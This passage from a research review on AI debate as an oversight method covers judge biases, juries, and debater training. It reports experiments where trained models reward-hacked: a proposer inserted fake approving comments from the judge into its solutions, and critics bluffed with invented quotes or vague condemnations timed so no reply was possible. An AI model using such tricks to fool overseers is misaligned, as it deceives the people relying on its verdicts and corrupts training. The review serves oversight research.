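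The last two stories don't look harder than the first two, since website readers and models did slightly better on them overall. The participants still did much worse on them, which makes a real advantage for the first speaker more plausible, but four stories are too few to establish one. A better test would use the same stories with the culprit's accuser speaking first for some readers and second for others.

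In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found the opposite when a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged debates about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The debaters took turns, and the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in every pairing of models but one. The questions had no agreed answers, so the result shows a bias but not how many mistakes it caused.

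The formats may explain the different results. In the 2025 debates, the second speaker could answer everything the first had said, and nobody could answer its last speech. In the detective debates, both rebuttals answered an accusation that the researchers had planned, so going second gave a debater little new to respond to. That left the effect of reading one side's account before the other's. People may form an impression from the first account and let it shape how they interpret the second.

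Speaking first also helps when models cooperate. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong and two weaker models discuss a question in turn and then vote. When the strong model spoke last, it had less influence and the group was less accurate. But those models could adopt each other's answers, whereas debaters usually have to keep defending their own, so this result is weak evidence of how an outside judge responds to order.

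### Simultaneous turns and swapped transcripts

A debate can be unfair because one side can reply to more of its opponent's speeches, or because the judge favours whichever side appears first or last on the page. These problems need different remedies.

Simultaneous turns deal with unequal replies, because both closing speeches then go unanswered.

One speech still has to appear first in the transcript, and model judges can be very sensitive to the order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, then choose again with the order reversed. Depending on the model, the choice changed in 24% to 53% of pairs. Choosing at random would change it in 50%. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where models judged legal arguments, reversing the order changed the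 winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

Judges differ in which position they favour, so a designer can't correct for this by assuming that they all favour the first. Earlier studies most often found a preference for the first answer, but the three judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) leaned towards the second. When Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same position in both orders, it chose the second in 794 cases and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed hardly any preference overall.

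The usual remedy is to show the judge the same debate in both orders. This works only with simultaneous turns. In an alternating debate, the second speech may answer the first, so reversing them would make the judge read the reply before the speech it answers. For their alternating debates, Carro and colleagues could only rerun the debate with the other model opening, which changes the speeches as well as their order.

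*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of models used as judges, describes a common rule of calling the result a tie when the verdicts from the two orders disagree, and traces it to early work on model judges. Suppose, hypothetically, that a judge follows the arguments in 60% of debates and is right in 90% of those. In the other 40%, it picks whichever side comes first. With one randomly chosen order, it is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% of the time. With both orders, it contradicts itself in the 40% and returns a tie, and is right in 90% of the rest. The rule keeps arbitrary verdicts from counting as wins, though it doesn't make the judge any better at following arguments. However, a training run gets no winner from tied debates, which could be a quarter to a half of all debates at the rates found for summaries.

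Swapping the debaters' order doesn't remove the judge's preference for a position, but it makes that preference affect both debaters equally instead of favouring whichever comes first. When Kenton and colleagues showed model judges both orders in 2024, the average position the judges chose stayed the same, and only its variance fell. The researchers also found that judges often had stronger position preferences in debate than in other formats. Judging every debate twice also doubles the compute required.

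A human judge who has read a debate in one order can't judge it afresh in the other, so different people have to see different orders. For their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues prepared each of their 100 debates in both orders. This makes the average result fair to both sides, but each person's verdict may still depend on the order they saw.

Neither remedy affects anchoring, jargon, fallacies or length, because these are part of the speech wherever it appears. Word limits restrict length, although a trained debater may learn to use every word allowed.

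## Pointing out the judge's biases

Rules about length and order can't remove a bias that the judge brings to the debate, but a debater can try to. He can tell her that something other than the evidence is pushing her towards an answer, such as a false belief, a stereotype, or the way the opponent has described the facts. Suppose a manager choosing between two job applicants leans towards the one who went to her university. The debater arguing for the other applicant tells her that she wouldn't have noticed the university if it hadn't been hers.

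Pointing out the bias gives the manager no new information about either applicant. If it works, she ends up with the opinion she would have had without the shared university. The other applicant benefits only if the rest of the evidence favours them, so the debater will usually need to give ordinary reasons as well.

### Strong judges and weak judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* conjectures that debates with a biased judge could be unbiased if she is willing to adjust once someone reveals her bias, but could be even more biased than she is if she is happy to accept statements that reinforce it. Debate would then improve the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsen the verdicts of those below it.

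Training could sharpen this threshold, because debaters learn to do more of whatever wins. If a debater who exposes a bias beats one who appeals to it 55% of the time, both will learn to expose biases. If exposing a bias wins only 45% of the time, both will learn to appeal to them. So a small difference between judges could lead to very different debates.

Irving and Askell call the threshold only an intuition. The range of judges in between could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many subjects. Irving and Askell also don't know whether people are above or below it. If most people are below it, it may be possible to select or train better judges. In forecasting, some amateurs predict world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts a year or two later.

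### The same application under two names

Irving and Askell propose a test based on a hiring experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving otherwise identical résumés names that sounded either White or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a response. In Irving and Askell's test, two debaters would argue about whether to call the applicant back before the judge decides. An argument against an applicant based on the name might seem obviously racist and turn at least some judges away from discrimination. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but the decision shouldn't depend on the name, so the difference in callback rates between the two groups of names measures the bias.

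One weakness, which Irving and Askell acknowledge, is that the judges would know they were in an experiment, while the original employers did not. Another is that a debater trained to win wouldn't need to mention the name. It could say that the applicant might not be "a good fit" and rely on the judge's stereotype to make that persuasive. The honest debater would then have to accuse the judge of a bias that nobody had expressed.

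To measure the effect of pointing out a bias, the experiment would also need debates in which nobody mentions bias and debates in which a debater alleges it falsely. It should check whether a warning makes the judge overcorrect. If a judge would call back 10% of applicants with one name and 7% with the other, a warning that raises the second figure to 13% has replaced the bias with an equal one in the opposite direction.

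None of the debate experiments described so far makes this comparison, so none measures how much an allegation of bias helps either side. In the detective debates, readers who noticed a rhetorical device were no more accurate than those who didn't, but no debater had pointed the device out to them.

### Correcting a false belief

The closest evidence comes from judges who start with a false belief about the subject. Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, and asked each participant which of two general statements about one of these developments was true. About half chose the false statement. The participants then chose between two more specific claims, read a debate about those claims between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

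The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose by about 16 points overall. It rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people who began with the true general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those who began with the false one, although neither change is statistically reliable on its own. A single consultant didn't improve accuracy but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

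The debaters did not know what the judge believed, so they could not tell her which of her beliefs was misleading her. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the honest debater mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who thought that no supersonic airliner had ever existed could drop this belief without anyone pointing it out. The experiment shows that argument can correct a false belief, but it doesn't test whether pointing out the belief would help.

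The next table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how often judges corrected a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

| Judges | Right before | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 35.2% | 10.5% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 41.0% | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 17.9% | 10.5% | 78.9% |

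The consultant changed people's minds from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. In debate, people corrected wrong answers more than three times as often as they abandoned right ones. At those rates, debate would improve accuracy only for judges who were right less than about 77% of the time beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at the same rate as people did, but it started with many more right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Its overall loss of accuracy could still be due to chance (*p* = 0.068).

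Results for other models were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models already knew the subjects well, so the researchers also instructed them to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate amplified whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models both to judge from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some models may have given more weight to the first instruction.

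### Beliefs that people hold strongly

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people often have firm opinions. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about seven points. With consultancy, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

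In the study, debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and by only 4.7 points for sceptics. The margins differ because consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so the smaller margin doesn't mean that sceptics learned less from debate.

Strong convictions were still harder to correct. After a debate, people whose initial answer was wrong changed it 62% of the time if they had little confidence in it, 50% if they had moderate confidence, and 33% if they had high confidence.

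The researchers also tried telling the debaters about the judge. They had GPT-4o play judges with the ages, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. Accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew these details and 77.3% when they didn't. Both debaters received the same information, so it may have helped them about equally. The researchers also didn't ask the debaters to point out biases, and a model playing a sceptic may not react to an accusation of bias as a real sceptic would.

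Research outside debate suggests that facts are the main reason people correct their beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed conspiracy theories with 2,190 people who believed in them, using evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that such conversations also weakened beliefs closely tied to prejudice.

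*Just the facts* compared eight versions of these conversations with 1,297 people. The effect remained when people were told that the AI wanted to change their minds, and when the AI gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that failed was the one in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Although the study didn't test naming a bias, this result suggests that telling a judge "you are biased" will achieve little unless the debater also shows what the judge has got wrong.

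### Trusting the system

A judge may also be biased towards an answer because she knows an AI system gave it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106 freelancers who answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which they could check online, and knew that GPT-4 was usually right but sometimes wrong. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

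The guidance did not help overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in the system's answers, even when they were wrong. Giving a judge more time to check is therefore not enough to make her impartial, because she may use the time to find support for what she already believes.

In an earlier experiment with 192 people, participants who consulted GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Participants who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues stress that they did not test longer debates.

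Designers can sometimes remove this bias without a warning from a debater. If two copies of a model argue for different answers, the judge doesn't need to know which answer the model would have given by itself. This is harder when one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, because the judge can see who proposed the answer. A critic could warn the judge that she is trusting the proposer's reputation, but a critic with a bad objection could say the same thing.

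### False allegations

Suppose in the necklace mystery, the judge suspects Fiona because of the heel marks in the carpet. The dishonest debater says, "You suspect Fiona only because she is the poorest guest." The judge can't easily disprove this, since people often don't know what influences them. A judge who is anxious to be fair may start to doubt a conclusion that the evidence supports.

An honest debater will usually allege bias when the judge leans towards the wrong answer, and a dishonest one when she leans towards the right answer. Let *q* be the share of judges who lean the right way before anyone alleges bias. Let *a* be the share of wrong leanings that a true allegation reverses, and *b* the share of right leanings that a false one reverses. The honest debater can then raise accuracy by *h* = (1 − *q*)*a*, the dishonest one can lower it by *d* = *q**b*, and the truth advantage is

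*h* − *d* = (1 − *q*)*a* − *q**b*.

If judges can't tell true allegations from false ones, *a* and *b* may be equal. The table assumes that both are 25%.

| Judges leaning the right way | *h* | *d* | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 points | 10 points | +5 |
| 60% | 10 points | 15 points | −5 |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 22.5 points | −20 |

When judges are usually right already, the dishonest side has more correct opinions to attack. For allegations of bias to help, a true one must be more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed as a false one at *q* = 60%, and more than nine times as likely at *q* = 90%. A judge can't solve this by ignoring all allegations, because *a* and *b* would then both be zero and her real biases would remain.

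The COVID-19 study offers slight evidence that advocates for wrong answers point out the judge's biases more often. Two models labelled the persuasion strategies in each transcript, and the category closest to alleging bias was probably "critical thinking". With sceptical judges, it appeared in 20% of the cases where the consultant was wrong and 15% where the consultant was right. With mainstream judges, the figures were 23% and 15%. But the category is broad, and encouraging someone to think critically isn't the same as accusing them of bias.

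### Making allegations easier to check

The easiest allegation of bias to check is that the judge holds a particular false belief, because the judge can check the belief itself. If a debater says, "You think supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, but Concorde carried passengers", the judge only has to find out whether Concorde did. A dishonest debater who wanted to call a true belief false would have to state something false, which the opponent could refute. An allegation about the judge's motives or feelings gives the opponent no such factual claim to refute.

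A misleading description is also fairly easy to expose. If one debater says that an operation has a 90% survival rate, the other can point out that one patient in ten dies. The two statements are equivalent, and the judge can ask herself whether her opinion changes with the wording.

Stereotypes are harder, but a debater can still make a claim that the judge could test. "You would call this applicant back if the name were different" is easier to test than the vaguer "You are prejudiced against this applicant." If fresh judges see the same application with another name and reach the same verdict about as often, the claim is probably false. Similarly, if judges still suspect Fiona in a version where she is rich, her poverty wasn't the reason.

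Testing for a bias with human judges takes many people, because each person can read only one version of the debate. An experimenter would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60%, and about 36 per version for a change from 50% to 80%. Testing every debate this way would be too expensive, but an overseer could test a sample to learn which biases the judges have. The test is much cheaper with a model judge, which can read both versions without remembering the first.

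Even a positive result shows only that the detail affects the verdict, so the debaters may still have to argue about whether it should. For example, a surgeon's age shouldn't count against them if it only triggers a stereotype, but a recent decline in their results should.

A rule could therefore require anyone who alleges bias to name the detail causing it, say which way it is pushing the judge, and give the evidence that should replace it. Judges could also write down their reasons before hearing the allegation. A judge who had already written "heel marks" could answer the claim that she suspected Fiona for being poor, though her list might leave out an influence she was unaware of. None of the studies above tried these rules.

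### Juries

If a judge can't be talked out of her biases, adding judges with different biases may help. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) make a theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the paper, a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce that risk.

Suppose a misleading argument fools 30% of judges. If jurors err independently and vote, it fools a majority of three jurors 22% of the time and a majority of seven 13% of the time. If they share a weakness, it fools the whole jury 30% of the time, however large the jury is. Voting can also make verdicts worse. Irving and Askell point out that by Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote strengthens whichever tendency the jurors have. Seven independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the right verdict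 71% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the jury is right 29% of the time.

Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted their votes afterwards. The juries' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Most of this improvement came from the debate. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the voters were right about 59% of the time after debate, and a majority vote of three independent people with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time.

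Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Independent votes were as accurate and didn't make people overconfident in this way.

Discussion did more harm among models. The researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told some copies to hold the true general belief and others the false one. The copies tended to adopt the majority's view whether or not it was correct. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

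In these uniform panels, wrong views also seemed to spread more easily than right ones. Without a consensus requirement, minority judges with the true belief gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with the false belief adopted it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Carro and colleagues see this as a possible challenge to the premise that lies are easier to refute than to defend. The evidence for that is weak, because the judges were talking to each other after the debate, and those with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more stubbornly.

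The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models with different invented backgrounds. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform panels of seven fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between three-judge panels was in the same direction but could be due to chance. The experiment can't show whether the models or the backgrounds mattered, and it did not include voting by diverse panels.

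Different models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models at deciding whether answers were correct. The best three-model jury scored 89.61%, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. A jury can protect against a bias only if some of its members don't share it. An overseer could check this by showing each member the same case twice, changing only the detail that might trigger the bias.

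The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study argued for positions the researchers had assigned and had not practised against these juries. A debater trained against a jury would look for an error that most of its members share.

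## What debaters learn to do when they are trained to win

In most debate experiments, the debaters follow instructions and don't learn from one debate to the next. The original proposal was to train debaters by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself many times. After each debate, the judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's speeches more likely and the loser's less likely.

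In a simple model of training, habits spread if they win more often than others, whatever their effect on the judge's accuracy. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of every kind of speech by its win rate, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%. If speeches containing a bluff win 60% of the time and other speeches win 40%, the odds of a bluff grow by a factor of 1.5 per round. A bluff that starts in 1% of speeches will be in more than half of them after twelve rounds.

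The same model shows how a proposer's accuracy can rise and then collapse. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 50% of its solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of those. Another 49% contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The last 1% are also wrong but contain a trick that makes the judge accept 99% of them.

| Rounds of training | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
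| Solutions the judge accepts | 75% | 90% | 91% | 94% | 98% |
| Solutions that are correct | 50% | 94% | 88% | 52% | 14% |

Training first replaces ordinary mistakes with correct solutions. Once the mistakes are gone, it starts replacing the correct solutions with ones that use the trick. The judge accepts more and more solutions throughout, so an overseer without an answer key would see only improvement. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

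A critic can stop the trick from spreading by exposing it often enough to push the trick's win rate below 90%, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions as often as before. But the critic's habits spread in the same way as the proposer's, and the critic gets the same reward for defeating a correct solution as for defeating a wrong one.

### The first training runs

In a 2023 research update, the AI company Anthropic described early training runs in which versions of its model Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. In earlier attempts, the models had often failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater now wrote a single argument without seeing the other side's. The debater's reward increased with how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

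Training made the debaters more convincing, and an informal reading of about 30 debates suggested that they were choosing better evidence. But stronger debaters had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy. Training the judge on the correct answers did raise its accuracy on new questions, from 73.1% to 77.7% averaged over the same set of debaters. A judge trained on the same questions without reading any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the improvement didn't come from learning what correct answers tend to look like.

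The judge's accuracy also depended heavily on the difference in skill between the two debaters. Training the judge reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. Self-play hides it because the debaters are equally skilled.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, researchers started with a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had learned to imitate debates by people and GPT-4. At each of the model's turns, they sampled two speeches for the same side and played both versions of the debate to the end. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When the trained model debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the model before this training, even though the training hadn't used the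 correct answers.

The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent. The judge accepted the consultant's answer 50% of the time after training, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, though that result was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o, which had taken no part in the training, then judged the speeches too. Its verdicts ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98). The two judges agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), which suggests that the consultant had learned what worked on one particular judge.

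An opponent probably discourages such habits because a speech without evidence looks weak next to one with evidence, a comparison that a lone consultant never faces. The task also favoured debate. The judge could not see the story and quotes were checked, so the easiest way to win was to give the judge more genuine information.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate could prevent reward hacking on problems where nothing is hidden from the judge. One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The proposer's accuracy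 started slightly below that and soon passed it.

Both players reasoned privately before writing what the judge would see. To train them, the researchers picked a turn at random, kept everything before it fixed, sampled several versions of that turn, and continued the debate from each to a verdict. They then reinforced the versions that did best. For comparison, they trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on the correct answers.

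| Training | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge only, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of what the proposer lost by learning from a fallible judge. The researchers calculated a 99.87% chance that the version with a critic had the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

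Without a critic, accuracy fell after its peak as training continued, but with one it stayed near its highest level. They consider this difference more important than the two-point gain. Anyone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't reduce accuracy if they train for too long.

To track whether the proposer was fooling the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

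(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Here *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 10 of the wrong ones scores 0.63. If it later accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, its score drops to 0.29, although its accuracy falls only from 85% to 74%. In the experiment, the judge's score fell steadily without a critic and took much longer to fall with one.

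The learning rate was four times lower with a critic than without one, and only half of each batch of examples trained the proposer. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, but it wouldn't obviously raise the peak, so it probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions in which the judge or an imaginary critic approved of the reasoning. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language, relied on unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

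In one of the problems, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in numerical order during the day. The secretary always types the top letter and finishes letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters left after lunch. The proposer noticed that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could still be on the pile and answered 2⁷ = 128. It then imagined the judge and the critic agreeing with this answer, and called it an "easy win".

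The proposer had wrongly assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. She may have typed it already, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, which brings the total to 704. The judge repeated the proposer's reasoning, including the mistake, and accepted 128.

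With a critic in the game, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other habits. Two simpler remedies failed. Reward hacking emerged faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it saw only one. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Tricks may spread so easily because the same false reassurance can fool the judge on many different problems, whereas a proposer has to learn many mathematical methods to solve them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the proposer that learned from correct answers did much worse on new ones, while the proposer that learned from the judge lost much less of its reward.

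### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often admitted that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. Its objections came to be of two main kinds. Some pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these convincing. Others quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but seldom a majority.

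In one debate, the task was to find the smallest possible value of a product whose two factors add up to 8. The proposer worked out a lower limit for one factor, calculated the product at that limit, and got about 15.86. The critic correctly objected that no positive numbers satisfying the conditions could reach that limit. The true minimum is about 15.97, and the judge ruled against the proposer. The objection was short and specific, and the judge could check it with algebra.

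The critic's instructions made no lasting difference. One critic had instructions to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Another had instructions to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, both behaved the same way, because both received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

The researchers also tried telling the players to mislead, instructing the proposer to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong final answer. At first the proposer complied, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because giving a correct solution was an easier way to win, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

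When the critic had similar instructions and the judge was weaker than usual, the critic continued to invent errors despite training, and the judge continued to accept them as real. The proposer's accuracy still rose to about the usual level. Kenton and colleagues call these instructions a relatively mild test, because training might not remove a deeply trained tendency to mislead so easily.

The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to see how long each side kept learning. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, while later critics stopped improving against the same proposer at about 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the players cycling through strategies that beat one another in turn.

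### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. This also ruins the proposer's training, since a judge that rejects everything rewards correct and wrong solutions equally.

The researchers therefore limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The proposer's original solution had no word limit. All three limits gave similar results, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the game, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

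A word limit also keeps the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. The objection about the unreachable minimum takes two or three sentences, but a flaw that runs through several steps of a proof may not fit into 150 words. The proposer would then have little reason to avoid such flaws. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the players are restricted in some way. They hope to find a restriction that still lets critics explain themselves.

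### When a reply is worth its turn

The researchers also let the proposer answer the critique before the judge voted, but this showed no benefit in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. With this judge, training with a critic was better than training without one. Adding the proposer's reply was better still, and brought the proposer's accuracy almost up to the level it reached with the ordinary judge and a critic.

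Because the judge had been weakened, the critic learned mostly to bluff instead of looking for gaps. It made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. A judge that can't work through the solution can't easily recognise such bluffs, but the proposer can point them out.

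Replies seldom changed a verdict in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, whose untrained critics raised few false objections. Suppose instead that a trained critic attacks every solution, 70% of the solutions are correct, and the judge believes 30% of the false attacks. Good replies could then correct up to 21% of all verdicts. (The figures are invented.)

But training alone doesn't make replies useful. The debaters trained on QuALITY stories also learned to win, but a second turn didn't help their judge, which could simply compare the two sides' quotes. Replies seem to matter most when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluff.

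When the proposer replied in its second turn, it also used capital letters and accused the critic of misrepresenting it. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the reply. Kenton and colleagues regard this as tentative evidence for longer debates, though they dislike how both players argued.

### Learning to convince the judge of the truth

The critic stopped improving early, so the researchers tested whether it was capable of more. They collected solutions from a fixed proposer and trained critics on them using the correct answers. One critic was rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. Another was rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, by either defending or attacking the solution, and it improved only slowly.

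Knowing the truth was therefore not the main difficulty. The researchers didn't establish what the main difficulty was, but they suggest that the judge may change its verdict too rarely or that its verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn from. Noise can easily hide the effect of a better critique. Suppose a better critique raises the chance that each vote is right from 80% to 85%. With eight independent votes, the share of right votes has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, nearly three times the improvement. The critic would need to try many similar critiques before the improvement showed reliably in the votes.

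The judge's instructions also made the task harder. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a flawed step can still reach the right answer. A judge that accepts the critic's point may therefore still have to solve the problem to know whether the flaw matters. Much of debate's advantage is supposed to come from sparing the judge that work.

### Critics that won with empty objections

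Another training experiment in 2026 had a less encouraging result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B, the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the questions were competition mathematics problems. In the longer version of the game, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained on the correct answers. But after about 50 steps of training, the judge began to reject more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, such as "incomplete" or "inadequate". In the longer game, it learned to agree at first that the solution looked right and denounce it only in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics also swayed a stronger judge, but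 more slowly.

The proposer could still improve as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a correct solution has twice the expected reward of a wrong one. An overseer who only wants a better proposer may therefore be able to tolerate a critic that gets most correct solutions rejected. But the judge's individual verdicts are almost useless with such a critic, and the proposer stops learning if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything.

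When one model plays both roles, as it did in these two experiments, another possible drawback is that the model people later ask for answers has also practised making up objections. Neither experiment shows whether this habit carries over to other tasks. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception to future work.

The experiment with Qwen models only illustrates what can happen. Its published curves come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic.

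### Choosing the best of many arguments

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, it spent about $500 generating 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. It then imitated training for each side by favouring whatever the judge scored best for that side.

The method is called best-of-*n*. It draws *n* solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. In a pool of *N* solutions without ties, the chance of choosing the one ranked *r*, where the lowest score has rank 1, is

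(*r* / *N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1) / *N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being chosen when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The critic's selection instead favours critiques that most reduce the judge's score. Since *n* can differ between the players, the researchers could optimise the proposer strongly without optimising the critic, or optimise both.

The 28 test questions were programming problems, coloured-grid puzzles and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. On the programming problems without a critic, stronger optimisation convinced the judge more often but made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the effect on accuracy. On the puzzles, optimisation raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

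Optimising the critic as well made almost no difference to average accuracy on any of the three tasks. Adding a reply improved the results for programs and puzzles but worsened them for Lean proofs. These patterns held across several debaters and judges. Arcadia Alignment leaves open the possibility that training a critic is useful, because its method can't detect small benefits and its questions may have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference.

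In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques improved the choice of solution a lot. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a reply. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from reducing noise in the judge's scores.

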